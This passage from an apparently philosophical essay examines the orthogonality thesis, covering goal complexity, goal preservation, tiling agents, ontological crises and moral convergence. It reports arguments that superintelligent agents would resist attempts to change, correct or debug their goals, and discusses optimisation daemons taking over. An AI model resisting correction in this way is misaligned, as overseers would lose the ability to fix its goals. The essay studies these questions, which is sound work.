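These figures apply to rankings with no pattern that would allow a shorter description. Some rankings have such a pattern. For example, an agent could write its 300 answers as a row of ones and zeros, read the row as a binary number, and prefer states with larger numbers. That sentence fully describes a strict ranking of all 2 × 10^90 states. But rankings with short descriptions are extremely rare, because there are fewer than 2^k descriptions shorter than *k* bits. Even with 20 features, fewer than one ranking in 2^11,000,000 has a description shorter than a megabyte.

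Almost all rankings are too complicated for any physical agent to hold, so the thesis is false if "more or less any final goal" means nearly all rankings. Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis must accept extraordinarily strong claims, including that there is some goal for which a highly motivated human society, with huge resources and a million years, would fail to design an efficient agent. That claim is true for an arbitrary ranking over 300 features, so he needs to exclude goals that are too complicated for any agent to hold.

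But this limit applies to every agent, however intelligent. None has 6 × 10^92 bits of memory, so none can hold the goal, and its absence is not evidence about how intelligence affects what agents want. The limit also can't favour good goals over their opposites, because adding a short instruction to the description of any ranking is enough to reverse it. An agent with enough memory for a benevolent goal therefore also has enough for its malevolent opposite, give or take a few bits.

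A storage limit can favour simple goals over complicated ones, but that is hardly reassuring. Bostrom thinks it is probably technically easier to build a superintelligence that values only calculating the digits of pi than one that values human welfare.

### Goals too rich for simple minds

Very simple minds lack the intelligence to hold some complex goals. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and moves away from harmful heat, but it can't want to keep inflation at 2%. That goal is short enough to state in fewer than 200 bits, but even if a biologist encoded the words in the worm's DNA, nothing in the worm would connect them with prices or use them to choose a movement.

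This gives a clear meaning to Bostrom's caveat about integration, which puzzled Cannon. In a footnote about measuring goals, Armstrong sets aside the closely related symbol grounding problem of how an agent's symbols come to refer to things in the world.

The literal claim that every level of intelligence can go with every goal therefore fails for simple minds. Armstrong overlooks this when he says that one can always make an agent stupider, so the thesis is really about highly intelligent agents. If the owner of a machine whose goal is low inflation removed its abilities one by one, the machine would at some point lose the concept of a price, and with it the goal. Armstrong's restricted thesis survives because it covers only highly intelligent agents.

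Simple minds cannot hold complex goals, but this limit does not apply to superintelligences. Greater intelligence gives an agent the concepts for more goals, unless a better understanding of the world also destroys some of its old goals.

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor accepts that complex goals may need intelligent agents, which she thinks the strong form already allows. But she argues that even for capable minds, some pairings of intelligence and goal are more natural than others, contrary to the strong form. A goal that reuses parts of a mind's machinery takes less extra description than one that doesn't. For instance, if a mind works by finding analogies between algebraic structures and the world, a goal about those structures takes little extra description.

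Taylor is right that pairings of minds and goals differ, but having the right concepts can't shorten a goal's description by more than its full length. For a goal that takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch, the reduction is at most about 1,000 bits, which is negligible in a program of several billion. The reduction could be significant for a goal as complicated as human values. However, a mind that understands people, steel and algebra already has most of the concepts for goals about any of them, so the reduction doesn't clearly favour one of these goals.

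### Pointing to a goal stored elsewhere

An agent may not need to contain a full description of its goal. A 2020 summary of *Superintelligence* describes Bostrom's example of an AI whose final goal is to realise, as far as possible, the values described in an envelope. The AI can't at first know what those values are, but it can form hypotheses about them and give each a probability, using what it knows about human behaviour and other texts people have written.

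Suppose the AI thinks there is a 70% chance that the envelope contains an instruction to make paperclips and a 30% chance that it contains one to make postage stamps. Its factory can make 100 items. If the AI makes paperclips without opening the envelope, it can expect to make 70 items of the right kind. If opening the envelope first takes as long as making five items, it will make 95 of the right kind. The AI therefore has a reason to open the envelope, even if it doesn't value knowledge for its own sake.

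A goal specified in this way can be much larger than the agent. The five-planet goal could be stored in a five-planet archive, though somebody would have to build the archive and the agent might wait a long time for an answer. The arbitrary ranking over 300 features would still be impossible, because the universe has no room for its archive. The envelope also wouldn't help the roundworm, because an agent needs some grasp of writing, meaning and evidence to guess what goal a text describes. Indirect specification therefore mainly helps minds that are already fairly intelligent.

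In a discussion under the Arbital article, Christiano (2015) listed ways in which the thesis might fail. He accepted that agents could probably hold arbitrarily complex goals indirectly, through a pointer, but noted that even the simplest pointer might be larger than the simplest goals. An agent that used a pointer would then be slightly less efficient than a paperclip maximiser. A few thousand extra bits stored in one place would hardly matter to a large mind, but Christiano worried about how far the content of the goal must spread.

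He suggested that, at some level of organisation, a system's behaviour may have to reflect its goals. The literal thesis seems to require the opposite, that an agent can do arbitrarily large amounts of internal computation mostly independent of what it wants. He imagined a system that devotes only one part in a billion of its storage and internal communication to its goal. If its parts exchange 10^12 bits a second, only 1,000 of those bits concern the goal, so the goal can directly guide at most 1,000 decisions a second, even if each decision needs just one bit. Everything on a smaller scale must run generically or rely on behaviour that already has the goal built in.

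An accountant can add up a company's figures without knowing what the company is for, but a designer who knows nothing about the product will make bad choices. Companies deal with this by giving people narrower tasks, and an AI could do the same. One part could work out that cheap steel leads to more paperclips, and another could search for cheap steel without representing paperclips at all. A companion page to the Arbital article argues that instrumental goals are almost as tractable as final ones. Its example is that getting milk from the refrigerator in order to drink it isn't vastly harder than getting it as an end in itself.

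This reply works well for simple goals, but a narrow task leaves things out. The part of an agent that looks for cheap steel may choose a supplier that poisons a river. A paperclip maximiser needs to include the river in that part's task only if the poison would affect paperclip production. An agent that cares about human welfare must pass on far more of its goal, or check the results more often. If Christiano is right about the overhead, it is probably greater for complicated goals. He said that he found human values a much more likely point of failure than paperclips, and that most plausible failures of the thesis would be bad news.

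He raised this only as a possibility, without estimating the loss, and put more weight on how little anyone understands such systems. In his view, the only robust argument for the thesis is that agents with unlimited computing power are probably orthogonal, which doesn't settle how efficient a limited agent would be. The objection counts against the strong form of the thesis but not the weak form, since an inefficient agent is still possible. How much the inefficiency would matter in a competition is a separate question.

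*Orthogonality is Expensive*, a post summarising an argument by a writer called Beren, also concerns efficiency. Beren argues that full generality takes too many resources to be practical, because a system needs fewer resources to handle specific recurring patterns than to handle everything. On this view, a design that can combine any goal with the same core intelligence is at one extreme of a trade-off between generality and efficiency, and real systems will be less general.

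That may be a good prediction about how engineers will build AI, but, as with AIXI-tl, the limits of one design don't refute a thesis about all possible designs. A machine that can pursue only paperclips, with that goal built into every part, would support the thesis just as well as one with interchangeable goals. Beren's argument would count against the strong form only if specialising brought much larger efficiency gains for some goals than for others.

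### Trimming a goal to save space

An agent might also shorten the goal it already has. Bostrom lists storage costs among the reasons for an agent to change its own final goals. If part of a goal is expensive to store or process, and is unlikely ever to affect a decision, the agent may do better by its present goal if it deletes that part. The size of the possible loss matters too. The agent should delete the part when

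cost of keeping it > chance that it matters × loss if it is missing.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser has a long appendix to its goal about how to value paperclips made of exotic materials. If it deleted the appendix, it could use the memory to make another 10,000 paperclips. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will ever come across the materials, and without the appendix it would then lose the equivalent of 500,000 paperclips. The expected loss is only 50 paperclips, so it deletes the appendix. If the chance were 1 in 10, the expected loss would be 50,000, and it would keep the appendix.

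Trimming is an exception to the dynamic reading, since the agent doesn't keep exactly the goal it started with. The exception is usually mild, because the agent uses its original goal to judge each cut and has most reason to remove what it expects to matter least. A more capable agent may also be able to store information more easily, and so have less reason to trim. It could archive the appendix and keep only a pointer to it. But the agent's estimates may be wrong, and a complicated goal has more parts that seem unlikely to matter. An agent that cares about human welfare might delete its guidance for a strange situation that later arises.

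### Are agents as tractable as their goals?

Arbital sums up its version of the thesis as "goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals". The argument is that if a system can work out which actions would lead to the most paperclips, connecting it to machinery that carries out those actions creates a combined system that pursues paperclips. The combined system needs no more planning ability than the first system had.

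Yudkowsky made the same point in a tweet. If a superintelligence can calculate which actions would produce a galaxy full of paperclips, he wrote, there can just as easily be one that takes those actions. The tweet came up in the discussion of *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial*, a post responding to Belrose's description of the thesis as "trivial, false or meaningless/confused". One commenter thought Yudkowsky's claim was trivially correct if "calculate" meant working out every last detail.

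The charge of triviality is fair if defenders keep adding exclusions to save the thesis. Anton Geraschenko (2016), the commenter who made the comparison with prime factorisations, noted that defenders already exclude circular preferences, and he expected more exclusions to follow.

Attributing goals very generously also makes the thesis empty. Armstrong points out in an earlier draft that any agent that makes finitely many decisions can be seen as maximising some utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a score. One can always invent a rule that gives the highest score to whatever the agent does. But then every agent, from a roundworm to a superintelligence, succeeds perfectly at its supposed goal, which leaves no differences in skill for the thesis to be about.

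Arbital's principle avoids both problems because the test of paid work measures how hard a goal is whether or not any agent has it as a final goal. The principle's prediction that an agent with that final goal could do as well without pay might therefore be false. An efficient agent must choose which experiments to run and which questions to think about, and the article acknowledges that separating facts from values doesn't explain how a paperclip maximiser would choose. It answers that the agent can rank questions by how much the answers would help it make paperclips. If good science required curiosity for its own sake, that answer would fail, and an agent that wanted only paperclips would be a worse scientist than a curious agent working for pay. Christiano's worry about medium-level behaviour would also refute the principle if some goals had to influence thinking throughout a mind when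 held as final goals but not when pursued for pay.

The principle does make the thesis narrower than Bostrom's wording suggests, because a goal can be tractable for one agent and intractable for another. It pairs each level of intelligence only with the goals that an agent at that level could serve if somebody paid it to. No payment would get a roundworm to control inflation, so the principle does not imply that a roundworm could have that goal.

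## Would an agent keep its goal after reflecting on it?

The dynamic reading of the orthogonality thesis requires an agent to keep its final goal over time. An agent that can examine and rewrite itself might decide that its goal is a poor one and adopt another. The usual argument that it wouldn't starts with Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. Suppose somebody offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. Arbital argues that he will refuse it if he knows what it does, because he expects that he would then murder people, which he now regards as bad. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser that considers rewriting itself to promote the welfare of all thinking beings will predict that its future self would make fewer paperclips, so it will keep its current goal.

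### What the argument assumes

The argument for goal preservation has four steps:

1. An agent chooses whatever leads to the best results according to its present final goal.
2. If it adopts a different final goal, its future self will work towards the new goal instead.
3. The future will then probably contain less of what the agent now wants.
4. So the agent has a reason to keep its present goal.

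Bostrom applies this argument only to final goals, because an intelligent agent routinely changes its instrumental goals as it learns. For example, a paperclip maximiser that discovers a better alloy will drop its plan to buy steel. The argument also covers changes that people try to make to the agent. According to the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, most goals would give a superintelligent agent an incentive to resist attempts to change or debug its behaviour.

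The conclusion is only that the agent has a reason to keep its goal, and other reasons may outweigh it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their goals, but he also discussed some that would want to change them. One of Bostrom's examples is an agent whose final goal is to become an agent motivated by compassion. An agent might also change its goals to win trust or resist threats, as Miller and colleagues describe.

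The second step assumes that the agent can predict what its future self will want. If it can't, it may knowingly risk its goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser can install an upgrade that doubles its output but has a 5% chance of scrambling its goal, after which it would make no paperclips at all. The upgrade multiplies expected output by 2 × 0.95 = 1.9, so the agent installs it. After 20 such upgrades, its expected output is 1.9^20, or about 376,000 times what it was, but the chance that it still wants paperclips is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The agent has probably lost its goal, even though each upgrade was the best choice for achieving that goal. It would strongly prefer a safer way to upgrade, but if there isn't one, valuing paperclips now doesn't guarantee that it will keep valuing them.

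The agent must also know what its goal is. Bostrom suggests that people often let their final goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) argues against goal preservation on the grounds that children become much more intelligent as they grow up but don't always keep their childhood goals. He also sees hints that more intelligent people are more inclined to change their goals in response to new insights. This is weak evidence about an agent that meets the argument's conditions. Children have no exact record of what they want and no way to keep it from changing, so childhood mainly shows what can happen when those conditions fail.

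Critics dispute the first step most. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal by some more fundamental measure, and switch to it. Häggström answered that an AI that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by that measure. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal of making paperclips.

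The circularity matters less if the question is whether such an agent is possible. A designer could build a machine that scores every plan, including plans to rewrite itself, by expected paperclips. To refute the thesis, Lindenfors would have to show that such a machine could not become highly intelligent, or that intelligence would change how it scores plans. Whether understanding morality could have that effect is a separate question.

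### Can an agent trust its successor?

An agent can't check every decision that a more capable successor will make, since that would require the successor's abilities, so it needs general grounds for trusting the successor's reasoning. Research on "tiling agents" concerns how an agent could approve of successors that reason as it does and share its goal, so that the pattern can repeat indefinitely, like tiles on a floor. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described how a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to a simple design for such an agent.

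Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system S, and acts only when it has proved in S that the action is good for paperclip production. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. The difficulty arises as follows:

1. To approve the successor, the agent must prove in S that whatever the successor does will be good for paperclip production.
2. Since the successor will act only on proofs in S, it would be enough to prove that whenever S contains a proof that an action is good, the action really is good.
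3. According to Löb's theorem, if S proves "if S contains a proof of P, then P is true", then S also proves P itself.
4. So the agent can prove that S is trustworthy about a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is good. It would have to check all the successor's actions in advance, which is what it was trying to avoid.

The agent also can't solve this by adding a rule to S that everything S proves is true. If the rule also covered the enlarged system, then by Löb's theorem that system would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. A stronger system can prove that everything a weaker one proves is true. An agent with ten systems of increasing strength could use the tenth and approve a successor that uses the ninth. That successor could approve one that uses the eighth, and so on. But each successor can prove less than its builder could, and the systems run out after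 nine successors.

Other partial solutions replace proof with probability, so that an agent can be confident in a successor's reasoning without proving it sound. By early 2017, according to Arbital, researchers had specified agents that keep their goals while reasoning about themselves and that handle uncertainty about logic. The computing time these agents need is roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they consider, so no physical computer could run one on a problem of any interest. If the time were 2^(2^*n*) steps for a proposition of *n* symbols, eight symbols would take about 10^77 steps and nine about 10^154.

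Löb's theorem doesn't support the view that intelligent agents must converge on benevolence, because the obstacle it creates is the same whatever the agent wants. A machine devoted to human welfare would have as much trouble establishing that its successor could be trusted as a paperclip maximiser would. The designs that avoid the obstacle also leave the choice of goal open. Arbital concludes that anyone who expects all AIs to end up valuing all thinking beings must believe that engineers could make these designs efficient only if the goals were benevolent.

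A critic can make the weaker claim that some goals are harder than others to combine with efficient thinking. Geraschenko pointed out that arguments about agents with unlimited computing power cover a wider range of minds than the ones people care about. He also noted that the Gandhi argument shows agents will try to preserve their preferences, but not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a reason to take this gap seriously. Idealised agents such as AIXI exist outside their environment and must be larger than it, and models of them tend to leave out reasoning about themselves. A real agent is a small part of the world it is trying to understand, so it has to approximate and take shortcuts, some of which may suit some goals better than others. The idealised designs therefore refute the claim that every possible mind converges on the same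 goal, but they don't establish the strong form of the orthogonality thesis for minds with limited resources.

### Circular preferences

Geraschenko also objected that the usual arguments for the thesis would equally support some agents that its defenders reject. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one unit of money to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A, it pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, which leaves it with A again and three units less. After 100 swaps it has spent 100 units and has C, which it already had after the first swap.

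If the space of possible minds is so large that it must contain a brilliant paperclip maximiser, it should also contain a brilliant agent with circular preferences. Yudkowsky replied that the argument from the size of the space may be too crude to do more than loosen people's intuitions, and that he didn't think the Gandhi argument supported circular preferences. He didn't explain why, but one reason is that the Gandhi argument only works if the agent can rank outcomes consistently. Suppose an agent with circular preferences considers becoming one that prefers A to B and B to C, and that would therefore get A and keep it. The agent currently prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so it can't tell whether the change would make things worse.

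An agent with circular preferences can still prefer having A and 99 units to having A and nothing, so if it looks ahead, it has a reason to stop trading. It could stop without changing its preferences, for instance by adopting a rule never to take back anything it has given up. Circular preferences therefore don't have to bankrupt an agent, but it avoids the loss by no longer acting on some of its preferences, which makes it less clear that it still has them.

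Yudkowsky's more important reply was that every argument he knew of that relies on the thesis still works if goals must be non-circular. A friendly superintelligence and a paperclip maximiser would both still be possible. He is right, although his reply concedes that high intelligence may restrict which preferences an agent can have.

By one count, excluding cycles rules out almost all possible patterns of preference. Ten options form 45 pairs, so there are 2^45 ways to choose the preferred option in each pair. Only 10! of these, about one in 9.7 million, contain no cycle. But those that remain include every possible ranking of the ten options, along with its exact reverse, so excluding cycles can't favour human welfare over paperclips. Geraschenko expected further exclusions, for instance from an understanding of symmetry. These would threaten the arguments about dangerous AI only if they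 ruled out some rankings because of what those rankings put at the top.

Another version of the objection is that the Gandhi argument would make beliefs as stable as goals. Arbital imagines someone who thinks the sky is green and refuses to become someone who thinks it is blue, because that future self would believe something false. However, an agent that thinks the sky is probably green still has a reason to look, because it knows that its sensors would give different readings under a blue sky and that accurate beliefs will help it act. A paperclip maximiser has no similar reason to make its goal depend on a sensor reading, because it doesn't expect this to produce more paperclips. This reply works as long as one can tell an agent's beliefs from its goals, which becomes harder when the agent stops believing that the things its goal was about exist.

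### When the goal no longer fits the world

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc studied agents whose goals depend on their ontology, their model of what exists. If an agent replaces its ontology with a better one, its goal may have no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis and argued that the agent must resolve it before it can plan. In his example, an agent that learned classical physics has the goal of keeping part of a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. In quantum physics, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the agent's new model may not include them.

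An agent can avoid the problem if its goals are about its own sensory input, as AIXI's are, because that input stays the same when the agent's theories change. De Blanc found this unsatisfying because people who build an agent usually care about its effects on the world, and an agent that cares about a signal may manipulate the signal.

He proposed instead that the agent translate between the two models. For each state in the new model, the agent works out which states of the old model it most resembles, and gives it the value those states had. To test a translation, the agent takes a state in the new model, translates it into the old one, predicts what an action would do there, and translates the result back. It also runs the test starting from the old model, and chooses the translation that makes the predictions in both directions as accurate as possible.

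De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. It could translate its goal as standing at the right end or, less plausibly, as standing one step short of it, because the corridor is longer than it expected. De Blanc's program searched from ten random starting points and found several competing solutions. The best one matched the new right end to the old one almost perfectly, and matched the new middle place about equally to the old corridor's two middle places. The agent would therefore go to the right end, as most people would expect.

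The result is less reassuring when a goal can be translated in more than one way. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand at the third of its four places. De Blanc's program gives the fourth of the five places a value of 1 and the third a value of about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth. If it had translated its goal by counting from the left, it would have gone to the third. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models.

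Chemistry provides a more realistic case. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that anything that burns contains a substance called phlogiston, which escapes during burning. Suppose an agent from that time wants its warehouse to contain as much phlogiston as possible, then learns that burning is a reaction with oxygen and that phlogiston doesn't exist. The agent could take "phlogiston" to mean a material's capacity to combine with oxygen, which accounts for much of what the old theory explained, or to mean hydrogen, which some chemists of the time believed was phlogiston. The table compares two ways of filling the warehouse, treating charcoal as pure carbon.

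| What "phlogiston" now means | 1,000 kg of hydrogen | 10,000 kg of charcoal |
|---|---|---|
| The oxygen that the material can combine with | about 7,900 kg | about 26,600 kg |
| Hydrogen | 1,000 kg | 0 kg |
| Nothing, since there is no phlogiston | 0 kg | 0 kg |

The first translation favours the charcoal and the second favours the hydrogen. The Gandhi argument can't be used to predict which translation the agent will adopt. According to that argument, the agent will choose whichever one leads to more phlogiston, but the meaning of "phlogiston" is in doubt.

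The third translation makes the agent indifferent between the two, but the agent may still have something to do. If it thinks there is a one in a billion chance that the old chemistry was right, its plans can differ in value only in that case. It would therefore plan entirely for that case, and might spend all its resources looking for phlogiston.

Geraschenko asked whether maximising phlogiston differs from maximising paperclips. He suggested that an AI might loosen its definition of a paperclip once it learns that static electricity can hold papers together. Yudkowsky didn't think the two goals should get different answers. Paperclips seem safer in everyday cases, since quantum physics changed people's understanding of what a paperclip is made of but not how many there are in a drawer. But a maximiser looks for whatever takes the fewest resources to make and still counts as a paperclip.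 If one translation of the goal requires a paperclip to weigh at least a gram and another allows a billionth of a gram, both may cover every paperclip that anyone has ever used. The second would still lead the maximiser to fill the universe with specks of metal that have no value under the first.

Tegmark thinks this kind of problem threatens almost any goal people might give an AI. He argues that an agent's incentive to improve its model of the world conflicts with its incentive to keep its goal, because in improving the model it may discover that the goal is misguided or undefined. He imagines an AI told to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance, but once it completely understands people scientifically, it finds that there are no souls. He thinks the same could happen to a goal such as maximising the meaningfulness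 of human life. He concludes that, of the goals we can currently program, only those about physical quantities, such as energy, entropy or the arrangement of particles, are sure to stay well defined, and that there is no reason to think any of these would keep humanity alive.

If Tegmark is right, the orthogonality thesis is false on the dynamic reading for a great many goals. But a goal that some possible discovery would leave undefined may never become undefined, because the agent may never make that discovery. Physics has removed souls from some people's picture of the world, but not paperclips or people. De Blanc's temperature example also suggests that goals about physical quantities are less secure than Tegmark thinks, since a goal about the movement of atoms was once such a goal. Tegmark's challenge is one of the four criticisms of Bostrom's framework that Häggström judged inconclusive.

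Tegmark adds that an AI that understood itself might come to find its goal banal and look for loopholes, as people do when they use contraceptives to frustrate what he calls the goal of their genes. But contraception isn't an example of an agent giving up its own final goal. As Tegmark says, people feel loyal only to their emotional preferences, and evolution never gave them the spread of their genes as a final goal. Someone who uses contraception can keep all the desires she had before she learned about genes.

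William Gillis (2016) argues in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* that people survive large changes in their view of the world, or ontological crises, because they have no single fixed goal. Different parts of the brain respond to a discovery differently, depending on mood and situation, and the person merges the responses. If this is the only way to get through an ontological crisis, any mind capable of pioneering science must be open to changes in its values. An AI too rigid to stop wanting paperclips would then be unable to make the discoveries that would make it dangerous.

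The argument's weak point is its conditional premise. De Blanc's corridor agent resolves a small ontological crisis by following a fixed procedure, without blending perspectives. Many discoveries also don't change what a goal means. An AI could work out how proteins fold, one of Gillis's examples of pioneering science, without any new doubt about what a paperclip is.

An ontological crisis can be harder to resolve for an agent with a goal of its own than for a paid worker. If aliens paid a chemist for phlogiston and she then found that there was none, she could ask them what they would accept instead. An agent that wants phlogiston for its own sake may have nobody to ask. Its designer could solve this by giving it a rule for translating its goal, or by telling it to defer to somebody's judgement, but such a rule would make the agent's program longer. The strong form of the thesis would fail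 badly only if the rule had to be very long or made the agent much worse at thinking, and nobody has shown either.

### Do beliefs and values come apart?

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Taylor argues that ontological crises are one symptom of a more general problem. She says minds with limited time and memory don't divide neatly into values that stay the same as the mind improves and beliefs that converge on the truth. She thinks much of what is in them changes with reflection, but different minds need not converge. She rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and what she calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals tend to converge as intelligence increases.

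One of her arguments generalises the point about circular preferences. Consistent preferences and probabilities take a lot of computation, so simple agents tend not to have them. Highly intelligent agents tend to acquire them, because inconsistent agents can lose money in a series of trades that each look attractive. Intelligence and values are therefore correlated, which counts against the strong form if "goal" includes inconsistent sets of preferences. But the correlation concerns the structure of an agent's preferences, and a paperclip maximiser can be just as consistent as a benevolent agent.

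Taylor also argues that the same behaviour can fit several combinations of beliefs and values. Suppose an agent can choose between a machine that makes six paperclips if it rains and one that makes four if it doesn't. If the agent thinks there is a 1/2 chance of rain and values all paperclips equally, the first machine is worth 1/2 × 6 = 3 to it and the second is worth 1/2 × 4 = 2. Another agent thinks the chance of rain is 2/3, but values paperclips made in a rainy world half as much. To this agent, the first machine is worth 2/3 × 6 × 1/2 = 2 and the second is worth 1/3 × 4 = 4/3. Every option is worth a third less to the second agent than to the first, so the two will always choose alike. Taylor infers that if beliefs aren't independent of intelligence, values probably aren't either.

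She considers this argument weaker than the one about consistency. The example shows only that an observer can't always infer an agent's beliefs and values from its choices. That doesn't prevent a designer from building an agent with a list of probabilities and a separate rule for scoring outcomes.

Her more specific argument uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It runs a betting market in which computer programs trade and a theorem prover settles the bets. Over time the probabilities become consistent with one another, and each approaches a limit. But for statements that the theorem prover can never settle, logic doesn't determine that limit. If a designer added a symbol for "how good this outcome is" to such a system, the system's judgements about goodness would also shift as it went on thinking,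 and logic alone wouldn't determine where they ended up.

This shows that one natural way of building a goal into a reasoner would let the goal change, but other ways might not. An agent that wants a sign to show the last digit of an enormous prime may change its guess many times as it calculates, but every guess is about the same digit. If a designer defines the goal by a formula whose meaning is already fixed, more thinking changes the agent's estimates of how well it is doing, but not the goal.

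Taylor's remaining arguments concern how messy minds are. If a designer joins a module for beliefs to a module for values and gives the system a lot of computing power, its searches may produce "optimisation daemons", subprocesses that pursue their own aims and take over. Christiano raised a similar possibility in a comment on the Arbital article. He suggested that a powerful agent might need constant effort to stop internal processes from spreading for their own sake, and that an agent with simple values might need less. Human brains are also hard to divide into beliefs and values. Conjecture's *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023) describes how people's first instinct is often to deny evidence that threatens their political values. Taylor adds that people develop their values partly through language and argument, which also change their beliefs.

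These are good reasons not to expect a typical mind to have a separate, fixed set of values, and they are a particular problem for anyone who wants to copy human values into a machine. They are weaker evidence about an agent designed to keep its values separate. A commenter on Taylor's post was confident that an agent could have an "immune system" against daemons. The commenter thought that the weak form survived her arguments, and that arbitrarily intelligent agents could in principle have any coherent goal they can state in an ontology close to reality. Taylor wrote in the discussion that things like paperclip maximisers seem possible and coherent, although she had some doubts about how their distant parts would coordinate.

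In the same discussion, Wei Dai, who had earlier written the post *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, suggested that there might be a general procedure for translating values from any ontology to any other, and said that the lack of a solution so far was very weak evidence that none exists. Taylor replied that ideally a new theory would agree with the old one and only add detail, but that changes in physics haven't been like that, so some distortion is unavoidable. An agent could measure the distortion and choose the translation that minimises it, but she thought the choice of measure would itself be more like a preference than something rationality could settle.

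The phlogiston case supports her on this point. Chemistry can't determine how much of the old theory the agent should preserve, or which parts. If the choice of measure is a preference, intelligence doesn't determine it either, and two equally intelligent agents could choose differently. That is a reason to doubt both that an agent's goal will stay exactly the same and that goals will converge.

How far Taylor's view is from the orthogonality thesis depends on how strongly intelligence influences values. She roughly guessed that the two axes are three degrees apart, or almost parallel, but admitted it was unclear what question she was answering. The reader who defended the weak form suspected the angle was more like 60 degrees, and neither of them offered a way to measure it.

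### Goals that are possible but unstable

A critic can accept that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and still doubt that it would last. Perhaps the slightest error in learning, copying or self-repair would make its goal drift, and the goal would never return to paperclips. If such goals also always drifted in a good direction, a paperclip maximiser would last only if somebody built it on purpose and protected it from every error.

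Häggström, drawing on a suggestion from Armstrong, describes an AI's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. The path may settle at some point, and that point's "basin of attraction" is the set of starting goals that lead to it. According to the orthogonality thesis, most points in the space are ones where a path can settle. If every sufficiently intelligent agent comes to adopt an objectively true morality, there may be only one such point. The number could also be somewhere in between, and designers would then have some freedom to choose an AI's eventual goal but would have to start it in the right basin.

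Whether small errors in a goal grow depends on how the agent is built as well as on the goal. Suppose a goal starts 0.001 units from where it should be, and the distance grows by 10% each time the agent revises itself. After 73 revisions, the distance is more than one unit. Now suppose the agent checks its goal against a stored copy and removes half of the distance at each revision, while each revision also adds a new error of 0.001. The distance will never exceed 0.002. The Gandhi argument gives an agent a reason to install such a correction. To show that a goal is unstable for every possible agent, a critic would have to show that no correction could keep the errors from accumulating.

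Storing copies of its goal protects an agent well against random damage. If it keeps three copies and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming corrupt, the chance that at least two become corrupt is about three in a million. But all three copies of "maximise phlogiston" would become unclear at the same moment, when the agent learned that phlogiston doesn't exist. Copies also can't help with errors the agent made before it could protect its goal, since it would preserve the wrong goal.

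A goal that has stopped changing may therefore still be one that nobody intended. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* describes this risk for reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their moral views until those views are perfectly consistent. The views themselves determine when the process ends, so a mistake in the set-up can easily make it end in the wrong place. An AI that began with a slightly garbled version of human welfare could keep making it more consistent and end up with a stable goal that no human would endorse.

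Instability also supports convergence only if goals drift in a common direction. Random errors would scatter them, and almost none would arrive at kindness by chance. Gillis suggests that goals might drift towards keeping as many future options open as possible. Even then, he doesn't expect the result to be safe, and he allows that a paperclip maximiser might drift into some very alien goal before becoming dangerous.

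## Would a superintelligence discover morality and act on it?

If there are moral truths, and no mind that recognises them can stay indifferent to them, then every sufficiently intelligent agent might come to want much the same things, whatever it wanted at first. A paperclip maximiser could then exist only while it was not intelligent enough to understand ethics.

### Four premises

The argument that intelligent agents converge on morality needs four premises:

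1. There are moral facts that bind every agent, whatever it wants.
2. A highly intelligent agent will learn these facts.
3. Learning them gives any agent a motive to act on them.
4. This motive outweighs the agent's other motives.

If all four are true, every highly intelligent agent acts morally. The argument fails if any one of them is false. Suppose a superintelligence turns a city into paperclips. If no moral facts bind it, it has overlooked nothing. If intelligence isn't enough to learn the facts, it may be brilliant at physics and mistaken about ethics. If knowing the facts doesn't motivate it, it knows that it is doing wrong and carries on. If the facts motivate it only weakly, it carries on because it wants paperclips more.

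Moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, supplies only the first premise, so it is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Arbital argues that a paperclip maximiser doesn't disagree with people about the value of human life, because it works out only which actions lead to more paperclips. Its behaviour would therefore be no evidence about whether human life has value.

Häggström includes moral realism among his challenges to Bostrom's framework. Dung's version of the argument combines realism with the claim that people can know moral truths and with moral internalism, the claim that moral judgements motivate whoever makes them. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that Dung cites, 65% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the same people answered both questions,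 between 6.5% and 41% favoured both views. The figure would be 27% if the two views were independent, but it is probably lower because Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

### Moral facts and mathematical facts

In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) argues that an AI able to take over the world would have to know calculus and understand that a bachelor can't be married, neither of which it could learn by observation. If it can work out mathematical facts and modal facts, which concern what is possible or necessary, it should be able to work out moral facts too. On this view, an AI that reasoned well about everything except ethics would be as odd as one that reasoned well about everything except black holes.

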